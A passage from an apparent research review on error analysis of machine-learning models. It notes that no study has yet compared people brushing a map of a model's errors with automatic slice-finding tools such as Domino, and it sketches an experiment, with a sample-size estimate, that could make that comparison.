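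None of these studies compares brushing a map with automatic search for the same effort. In 2023, Plumb and colleagues wrote that the benefits of showing people such a map, relative to fully automatic clustering, "have yet to be studied systematically". The experiments with AnchorViz, ESCAPE and the video displays compared a display with random samples, uncertain examples, a plain list or a query language. Johnson and colleagues compared two automatic tools with randomly chosen errors, but did not give participants a map.

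Their design could be used for the missing comparison. One group of people would brush a map of a model's errors, another would read the groups that a tool such as Domino returned for the same model, and both would have the same time to write descriptions. The researchers would then check each description on examples neither group had seen. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% correct, they would need about 170 descriptions per group, nearly four times as many as Johnson and colleagues had for each method. They would also have to decide whether to count training as part of the effort. Participants in the first AnchorViz study spent 30 to 40 minutes on instruction and practice before their 20 minutes with the display, while reading a page of 20 photographs takes far less preparation.
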